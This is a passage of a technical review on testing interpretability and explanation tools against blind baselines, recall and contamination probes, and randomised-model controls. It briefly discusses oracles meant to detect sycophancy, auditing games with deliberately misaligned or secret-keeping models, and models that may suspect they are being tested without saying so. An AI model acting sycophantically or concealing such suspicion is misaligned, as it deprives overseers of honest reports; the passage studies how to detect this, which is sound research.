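The evaluator withholds whatever the explanation should depend on: the code for a model that explains source code, the experimental results for an agent that studies circuits, or the activations for an activation verbalizer. The evaluator normally still provides names, the task description and the conversation transcript.

What the uplift measures depends on what the evaluator removes. If the evaluator removes a function's body but leaves its name, the uplift measures what the body adds to the name. If the evaluator also removes the name, an explainer that reads only the name will still show an uplift.

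The context given to a blind baseline can change its score a lot. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, studied a model that reasons in writing and sometimes backtracks, often with the word "Wait". They gave an oracle the activations from a few tokens around the backtracking and asked questions meant to reveal why the model was turning back. As a blind baseline, they gave a language model only the text of those tokens, and it got none of 181 cases right. When they added the user's prompt, it got 51 right. Investigators nearly always have the prompt, so the second baseline is more useful, and the oracle looks much less impressive against it.

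The run with the artifact also needs fair conditions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that, on a similar backtracking task, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. A model that read the full text scored between the two, and the oracle matched it at about 20 tokens. The same oracle would have shown negative or positive uplift depending on how many activations the evaluator supplied.

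### How good the blind explainer has to be

If the blind run uses a weaker model than the run with the artifact, the uplift will include the difference between the models. Using the same model for both runs solves this when a model is explaining code. It's harder with interpretability tools, because their output goes to a reader and the uplift depends on what that reader could have worked out without the tool.

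Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They gave Qwen either the text itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations while reading it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. Bazzani and Mossing wanted to find knowledge that Qwen has and can't report, so Qwen was the right model to give the descriptions to. An auditor who can give the text to Opus has much less to gain from them.

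The uplift can even be negative for a stronger reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict what the explained model would do. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors, but the strongest did better without them.

The wording of the prompt also affects the blind score. An explainer asked to explain a function without being given the code may reply that the code is missing. That reply is right in ordinary use, but here it would score zero and inflate the uplift. The usual fix is to tell the model that the artifact is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and its accuracy was lower than when they sent the same questions without mentioning the missing images. They suspect that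 a model becomes more conservative when told to guess, though they haven't shown the mechanism. An evaluator can try both wordings and keep the higher blind score.

Training can raise the blind score further. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. An untrained blind baseline would have missed much of what the questions' wording reveals about the answers.

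### Predicting what an edit will do

When the artifact is a model's behaviour, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, the pipeline that found the randomNum error, to apply this idea to behaviour that nobody had planted.

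CHIVE's main test used 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each from Gemma-3-27B. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could answer from a single response, and this question then stayed fixed. Opus then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses to each version, and the other model counted how often the behaviour appeared. Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported the explanation Opus drew from them. Each investigation cost about two dollars.

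Karvonen and colleagues used claims about single edits as the answer key instead of those explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably wrong in part. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They dropped edits that fell in between, which limits the influence of chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss, because Opus had selected each of them as promising enough to test. After filtering out vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

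The blind predictor received the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label. No predictor could edit the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment.

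The table gives each predictor's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information given to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
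| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the nine uplifts is positive. Most are negligible, but two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. Karvonen and colleagues still found no uplift after varying the number of calls and of activations per call, switching the target model to Qwen3-8B, and restoring the claims they had filtered out. They also found none after having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

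The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of those changes were towards "this edit has no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

One of the spoiled answers came from an earlier run. A user had asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool. With just the transcript, the predictor leaned towards the correct answer, that changing this default would change Gemma's choice. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one. With those descriptions added, the predictor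 switched to the wrong answer.

The descriptions tended to mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The predictor needed evidence of whether one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions it had selected stated a causal link for only three.

### Why the same tools help with fine-tuned models

All three tools had done well in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for something that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, report that agents with a natural language autoencoder beat the baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model.

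Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answer can be found. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are unrelated to the prompt. You can often find a Taboo model's secret word by looking at which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Someone with only the transcript can't do this, so the blind score is low and the tool could improve on it a lot. But when Gemma misbehaves on an ordinary prompt, the cause is typically something in that prompt, which the blind predictor can also see.

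This seems to explain why the tools have less to add. But the blind predictors were far from perfect, and it doesn't explain why the tools failed to make the improvements that were still possible. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a blind baseline on four published case studies in which an autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predated the case studies, and asked for five hypotheses. In six of the eight combinations of model and case, the published cause was among the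 first three guesses every time, and the lowest rate was 6 out of 10. An investigator could therefore have thought of these causes without the autoencoder, though it may have helped confirm them.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss the test's limits. Anyone who can sample from Gemma can make the edit and count the responses, so predicting the result has no direct use. The prediction task stands in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested and didn't mention it. Anthropic uses these tools on such questions in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The behaviours there tend to be more sophisticated than Gemma's coding mistakes, and the claims often concern what a model believed. Activations may represent such beliefs more clearly than they represent the causes of a coding mistake. But most of the case studies in the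 system cards don't include a transcript-only comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on the test either, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

### When the activations contain the text

Activation verbalizers need an extra blind run. Suppose a model working on a maths problem writes "modular arithmetic" and then backtracks. Its activations at the next few tokens still carry information about those words. Activation oracles are trained to recover such words, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples asked for words just before or after a given position. When a user asks what the model is uncertain about, the oracle can therefore answer "modular arithmetic". That answer may be correct, and it does depend on the activations, but someone could also have given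 it after reading only the transcript.

Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. If the evaluator only removes the activations, the oracle loses the phrase and does worse, so the test credits it with an uplift. To catch text inversion, the evaluator also has to give an ordinary language model the text that the activations came from, and see whether it answers equally well. (With such a baseline, Li and colleagues matched the verbalizers they tested on an existing set of questions.)

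The run without activations is still worth doing, because the oracle may already know the answer. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle built from one of those models gave comparable or better answers without activations. In the conference abstract of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they call for both kinds of check to become standard.

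The text check removed more than half of the oracle's successes on backtracking. The oracle gave a correct and specific answer for about 230 of 2,300 reasoning turns. In roughly 130 of those, a language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

Another approach holds the nearby text constant and changes only the information the model has. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a key fact missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They took neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", from the model's own reasoning on the complete puzzle and spliced the same tokens into its reasoning on the incomplete one. In both cases they asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. The oracle answered yes for 59% of the phrases with the complete puzzle and 57% with the incomplete one, and its answer was the same for 53 of the 54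 phrases. It never identified the missing fact. When the model wrote freely about the incomplete puzzle, the oracle answered yes 78% of the time, so its answers seem to have depended more on the wording than on whether information was missing. It's also possible that the activations at such bland phrases hold no trace of the missing information, in which case no oracle could pass.

They also edited earlier steps in the reasoning so that the model turned back for a new reason while the tokens under study stayed the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all 8, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens under study.

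### Questions that the text should not answer

Bauer and colleagues tried to make both the training and the testing of oracles resistant to text inversion. For training, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. Replacing the older question-and-answer data with these questions improved their oracles more than any other single change.

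AObench, their suite of eleven tasks, has the same aim but doesn't use those questions. In one task, the oracle must predict which answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning and demanded an answer. In another, the oracle must name a Taboo model's secret word. A third builds on the idea behind the swimming-pool puzzles: the oracle receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts and scores by giving meaningfully different answers.

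Questions may contain clues from the text even when their writer was told to avoid them, so Bauer and colleagues advise others to check their questions against a model that has only the text. They trained such a model on the same tasks as an oracle, with all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this experiment early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information, but people who want to monitor a model would do as well by reading its text.

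The headline chance-adjusted scores on AObench rose from 0.244 for the original oracle to 0.435 for the improved one. A model that reads the text without the artifact will usually beat chance, so neither score measures how much the artifact adds.

Scoring by accuracy can also hide a real signal. On a task about sycophancy, in which the oracle must detect that a model changed its answer to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and 0.30 for two sycophantic responses, and 0.35 and 0.20 for two honest ones. All four are below 0.50, so it answers "No" each time and is right only about the honest ones, for an accuracy of 0.50. But the AUC is 0.75, because the sycophantic response has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a sycophantic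 and an honest response.

Bauer and colleagues think this habit largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found oracles were near chance at detecting sycophancy. That can't be the whole explanation if the earlier team calculated its AUCs, which were 0.60 at best, from probabilities. An AUC calculated from bare yes-or-no answers would miss the signal just as accuracy does. The earlier test also used only 20 prompts, so its estimate is rough. It's worth reporting both measures for a blind baseline, because the AUC shows whether the answers contain any information, while accuracy is closer to what a user gets from asking a single question.

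### Reading a result of zero

Zero uplift doesn't prove that an explainer ignored the artifact, because two runs may reach the same score in different ways, as Opus's did when the autoencoder corrected some of its verdicts and spoiled others. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same point about inference datasets.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a tool can still learn from zero uplift that, on questions like these, they would have predicted the model's behaviour about as well by reading the transcript.

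A positive uplift can also mislead, because it doesn't show which part of the artifact helped. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier labelled 70.1% of inference items correctly from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with one word of the premise added, and 88.3% with the full premise. Some of the apparent benefit of reading the premise therefore came from a shortcut that the hypothesis-only check couldn't detect. The same problem arises with code. Removing a program also removes its names and comments, so an explainer that reads only those will score better with the program than without it. An evaluator can measure this with a third run that keeps the names and comments but blanks out the rest of the code.

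## Checking whether the explainer has already seen the answer

Suppose an explainer answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the artifact. It may remember the artifact itself or a published explanation of it, or it may be guessing from the type of artifact. The blind baseline doesn't distinguish between these. Recall doesn't help with a program that someone wrote yesterday, so a score that depends on recall will overstate how well the explainer handles new work. Guessing also works on new programs if they are typical.

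### Probing for recall and for guesses

An evaluator can test whether an explainer can recall a published explanation by naming the artifact and asking the explainer to describe it before showing any evidence. Only details that nobody could infer, such as the number of an attention head, count as recall. To test for recall of the artifact itself, the evaluator can give the explainer the start of a passage of code and ask it to continue word for word. The evaluator can measure guessing by describing only the task, without naming the artifact, and asking for the most likely explanation.

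Both kinds of recall appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, each paired with the fix human programmers wrote. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 one task's number and a hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model named the right file, class and method in Django, a framework for building websites. It also wrote a check for a missing username or a missing password, as the real fix does, although the hint doesn't mention passwords.

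In another task, hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model seems to have remembered Django's release notes, which are a published account of the code.

A model may recall something under one prompt and not under another, so a single failed probe is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per task, adapting its approach to the answers. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have revealed it in its questions, so a second judge checked those questions in every case of strong recall.

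Even successful recall doesn't show that the model used what it remembered. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting contamination, takes from Magar and Schwartz a distinction between memorising a test item and exploiting it, and a model can do the first without the second. (Contamination is the presence of the artifact or its published explanation in the training data.)

Comparing results across artifacts gives better evidence of whether the explainer relies on prior knowledge. The evaluator tests it on famous artifacts, obscure ones of the same kind, and ones made after its training cutoff (the date its training data ends). An explainer that relies on recall should do worse on the obscure and recent artifacts. It is difficult, however, to find sets that are otherwise equally hard.

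### An agent that knew the circuit

Haklay and colleagues ran into both recall and guessing while testing their Claude-based agent. They took six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than (a war's end year must follow its start year) | GPT-2 Small | 4 MLPs and 8 heads | 2 |
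| Acronyms (which letter completes CE for Chief Executive Officer?) | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects (what colour is the pencil?) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking (what does box F contain?) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

MLPs are the parts of a layer that process each position in the text separately. The agent studied one component at a time and wrote a description of its role. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, with three to five hypotheses a round. HYVE, by contrast, tests one hypothesis at a time and stops after three. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 judged the results by comparing them with the published roles.

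For comparison, Claude in a one-shot version wrote descriptions from a fixed batch of experimental results and could not run more experiments. Both versions' descriptions matched the published roles fairly well, and the agent did no better overall.

A match is less impressive when there are few roles to choose from. In the greater-than circuit, the published role of all four MLPs is comparing the years, and the published role of all eight heads is finding the start year. Someone who knew only which components were heads could guess all twelve roles correctly.

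Claude recited the circuit for Mary and John after the researchers gave it only the circuit's name and one example sentence. GPT-5 also knew the circuit, though less well. Both models named heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 as "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. GPT-5 gave only one of the four heads that Claude listed as suppressing the wrong name, and it wrongly credited the original paper to Anthropic.

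Over several attempts, Claude always replied that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it often went on to guess how such a circuit would have to work. Early heads would link each object to its box, middle heads would carry that information along, and late heads would find the box in question and copy out its contents. This broadly agrees with the published account. However, in the response that Haklay and colleagues print, Claude placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29. A judge that compares only roles would miss this error. The prompt hadn't said which model the circuit came from.

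Haklay and colleagues give three reasons why recall is easy to miss. First, Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the circuit, so reading the transcripts would not have revealed the recall. Second, most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terminology. For instance, the agentic version described head 9 in layer 9 as a "human recipient identification" mechanism, although the one-shot version called the same head a name mover. Third, and most surprising to them, neither version reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though Claude could effectively recall them. An evaluator might reasonably have taken those errors as a sign of independent work.

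### Mixing real results with noise

Knowing that Claude could recite the circuit, Haklay and colleagues wanted to find out whether it relied on that knowledge or on the experiments. They corrupted the experimental results by degrees. For each result, such as the share of attention that a head gives to each word, they made a second version with the same numbers in random order, and then mixed the two:

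mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × permuted result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled numbers. If Claude were ignoring the experiments, its accuracy should hardly change as α increases. The researchers tested α at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, three times each. Accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and then dropped substantially, for both the agent and the one-shot version.

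The drop shows that memory alone can't explain the scores. When the results became bad enough, Claude's explanations went wrong, although it could have used what it already knew about the circuit.

Haklay and colleagues offer two readings of the flat part. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise. Some arithmetic suggests the second is quite possible. Imagine a head that gives 80% of its attention to the right name and 5% to each of four other words. With α at 0.7, the right name typically keeps about 28%, while a random word gets about 58%, so that prompt alone would be misleading. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the real one stays on the right name. Averaged over many prompts, the right name gets 38% and each other word about 16%. At α = 0.9 the averages are 26% and 19%, which would be much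 harder to tell apart in a handful of prompts.

An explainer with no memory of the circuit might therefore produce the same flat stretch in accuracy. Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude can't recite would show whether accuracy holds up equally long. Haklay and colleagues ran the test only on the indirect-object task.

The score at α = 1 isn't a true blind baseline either, because false results can lead an explainer to abandon an answer it would have given without seeing any results. A low score there may therefore underestimate what the explainer remembers.

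### Scoring without the published answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. One set of a head's weights determines which positions it takes information from, and another determines what it passes on. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped each set separately and measured, across 40 examples, how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and averaged the results of the two swaps to get the distance between the heads.

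They then used these distances to judge how the agent had grouped the heads. The usual measure for this is the silhouette score, which for one head is

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the silhouette is 0.5. Scores near 1 mean that the groups are tight and well separated, and negative scores mean that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

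| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

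(The greater-than circuit is missing, presumably because the method covers only heads, and all the heads there belong to one group.)

The published groups score higher than random ones on every circuit, so the swap score measures something real. The AI's groups usually score between the two. On three circuits, its best run scored higher than the published groups, which would be impossible if runs were graded by how well they matched those groups. In four of the five circuits, runs with higher swap scores also tended to agree more with the published groups. In the fifth, Pythia, the two were practically unrelated.

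The score has a narrow use, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It measures the grouping but not the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and explain every group wrongly. It also doesn't detect recall. If Claude had recited the published groups for the GPT-2 circuit, it would have scored 0.21, as high as the best run.

### Judges that know the answer

GPT-5's knowledge of the circuit could distort the scores even if the agent had none. The agent's final summary for one head starts with "Layer 9, Head 9". A judge that has memorized the paper can pick the right role from this label alone. It may also read the published meaning into a vague description.

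An evaluator can ask the judge the same recall questions they asked the explainer. They can also easily test whether recall affects the judge's decisions by pairing the right label with an empty or wrong description and counting how often the judge still picks the published role. Removing the labels is a sensible precaution whatever the results.

### Obscure and recent circuits

Another remedy is to use circuits with no published explanation for the agent to remember. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests HYVE on 84 small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) that other researchers had built to carry out short programs. The correct role of each component follows from the program. HYVE's developers left out two other models in the collection, both for the indirect-object task, because an agent might remember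 the answer.

HYVE labelled up to 79% of the components correctly and identified the overall task up to 83% of the time, depending on the language model it ran on. But it also received five examples of each model's inputs and outputs, which can reveal the task. One model turns the letters c, x, a into 0, 1/2, 1/3. A person might well work out from a few such examples that the model computes the fraction of letters so far that are x.

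The coding agent Claude Code was given the same materials as HYVE for 31 of the models and identified the task equally often, 77% of the time. In 4 of the 31 cases it explained the model without ever loading it, and in another 12 it only observed the model without intervening to test its explanation. The use of obscure circuits had made recall unlikely, but guessing remained possible. The developers also tried removing HYVE's observation and validation stages separately. Each change lowered task accuracy, by 1 to 18 points, but neither version was a blind run because HYVE could still examine the model in the remaining stage.

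HYVE's developers also tested it on a recently described circuit that Meta's Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing the circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested. Human raters judged 8 of 10 descriptions correct when HYVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recall of that paper is unlikely to explain the correct descriptions, at least for Claude and GPT, but these two models may have known earlier research on how language models do arithmetic.

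### Finding the bug without the code

Research on code has gone further with these comparisons, because there are far more programs than explained circuits. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a software project and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed fixing. The models saw no code and no list of files. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

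A high score here doesn't prove recall of the fix. Some reports mention the file, and a model that knows a popular project may know where its parts are. Liang and colleagues therefore compared several sets of problems and also scored the reports that contained no file paths or import statements separately. Averaged over the ten models, the values in their charts are:

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports without paths |
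|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench problems | 64% | 57% |
| Newer problems from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Problems from other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular problems and also have a general advantage on SWE-bench projects. The charts support the first conclusion better than the second, because on newer problems the models did no better with SWE-bench projects than with others. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50–68% for the newer problems, while its chart shows 43–59%, and the higher range would strengthen the second conclusion. Differences in difficulty could also account for part of the gap between old and new problems.

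One experiment tested for word-for-word recall by showing models the code just before each fix and asking for the next lines. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the real fix exactly in 32% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 12%. Some fixes are a single short line, which a model could get right without having seen it. The experiment didn't include a set of newer problems to measure how often that happens.

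These models and the benchmark are now old. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three produced exact details of some problems or fixes. OpenAI's reviewers also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of recall.

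Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened this and two related benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious problems out of its headline figures.

### Disguising a familiar program

An evaluator can make a famous program unfamiliar instead of looking for an obscure one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first checked for recall on SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model the problem descriptions piece by piece, without access to the code, while human experts looked for details in its responses that it hadn't yet been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18%.

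They then disguised the projects by rewording the problem descriptions, renaming files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code, without changing what the programs do. The share of problems solved fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Renaming had the largest effect.

The drop may come from lost familiarity, but the new names may also describe the code less well. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This suggests, though only weakly, that the disguise doesn't make problems harder in themselves. On the older problems, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same loss here would be only four or five problems, a difference that chance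 could hide.

The disguise had less effect when the task was to answer questions about a project, which is closer to explaining it. On 144 questions, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. DeepSeek took 43% more steps, so it seems to have made up for the unfamiliar names by reading and searching more.

### Canary strings and membership tests

The makers of a test can try to keep it out of training data by putting a canary string in every file. This is a unique sequence of characters that lets AI developers find the files and remove them. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. The method works only if developers filter for the string, and it misses blog posts that quote a question without the string. Canary strings are even less useful for published explanations of circuits,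 which are ordinary research papers that their authors want people to find.

Membership inference methods estimate, after training, whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most rely on the fact that models assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models also assign high probabilities to any predictable text, so the methods need to correct for predictability. One of the simplest methods, called Zlib, compares how improbable a text is under the model with how small an ordinary compression program can make it.

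These methods don't work well enough to settle individual cases. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They compared texts from the training data with similar texts that weren't in it, matching the two sets for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods reached an AUC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the sets were left unmatched, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so differences in style between the sets can make a method look excellent or terrible. To check their matching, Shi and colleagues also ran a blind baseline, a word-counting classifier that didn't use the model. It scored 0.50 on the matched sets, no better than chance.

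*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) explains that stronger methods require training several additional models for comparison, which few evaluators can afford. Most methods also need the model's probabilities, but companies often provide only the text it generates.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found a way to work from text alone. They point out that comparing a model's fix with the real one is unreliable. A model can arrive at the same fix by reasoning from the bug report, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. They test instead whether the model has seen the project. They look for words that recur in the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from the preceding code, then give the model that code and count how often it produces the word. If a model that never saw the project would succeed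 with probability P₀, the probability of at least k successes in n attempts is

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With P₀ = 0.1 and 20 attempts, two successes are what you would expect by luck, but six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. (The full method gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

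In a second step, Wu and colleagues check the project's public history to see whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. The two steps together had an AUC of around 0.9 on three open models with known training data, compared with about 0.5 for four standard methods. The second step doesn't query the model, so a positive result means the model was probably exposed to the fix but may not have memorized it.

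Wu and colleagues then removed the problems with probable exposure from SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark. On medium-difficulty problems, the success rates of the ten leading systems fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 but only 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. But in Liang and colleagues' experiment, word-for-word recall rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus. Newer models may have memorized more of the fixes while depending on them less, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

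## Random and mismatched models as controls

A blind run can make the explainer refuse or hedge. An evaluator can avoid this by supplying an artifact that has the right form but can't support the explanation, such as a network with random weights, the activations from a different input, or the experimental results for a different component. A grounded explainer should change its account or report that it finds nothing. If the explainer gives the same explanation as it did for the real artifact, that explanation didn't depend on what the evaluator changed.

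### Heat maps that outlived the model

The test became well known through image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map of an image, meant to show which pixels mattered to the classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network to calculate this.

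In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers. They did this in 17 steps, from the output towards the input, and after each step they compared the new saliency maps with the originals. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did. A map like that can't help debug a model, because it would look much the same whether or not the model had the bug.

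Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

map value = pixel value × gradient

In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so multiplying them by any gradient gives a map value of 0. A pixel in the digit might have the value 0.9. With a real gradient of 0.2 its map value is 0.18, and with a random gradient of −0.3 it is −0.27. If the map is displayed without signs, the pixel is bright in both cases and the map traces the digit. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs. The correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but when they ignored signs the maps remained similar, and people could still make out the bird in the picture.

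They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it can only guess on new ones. Its guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, which makes it similar to text inversion, but for images.

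*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a later reply, reports that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When an image contains one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The reply therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. A method can therefore fail the test on images for which even a correct map would look much like the input.

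### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

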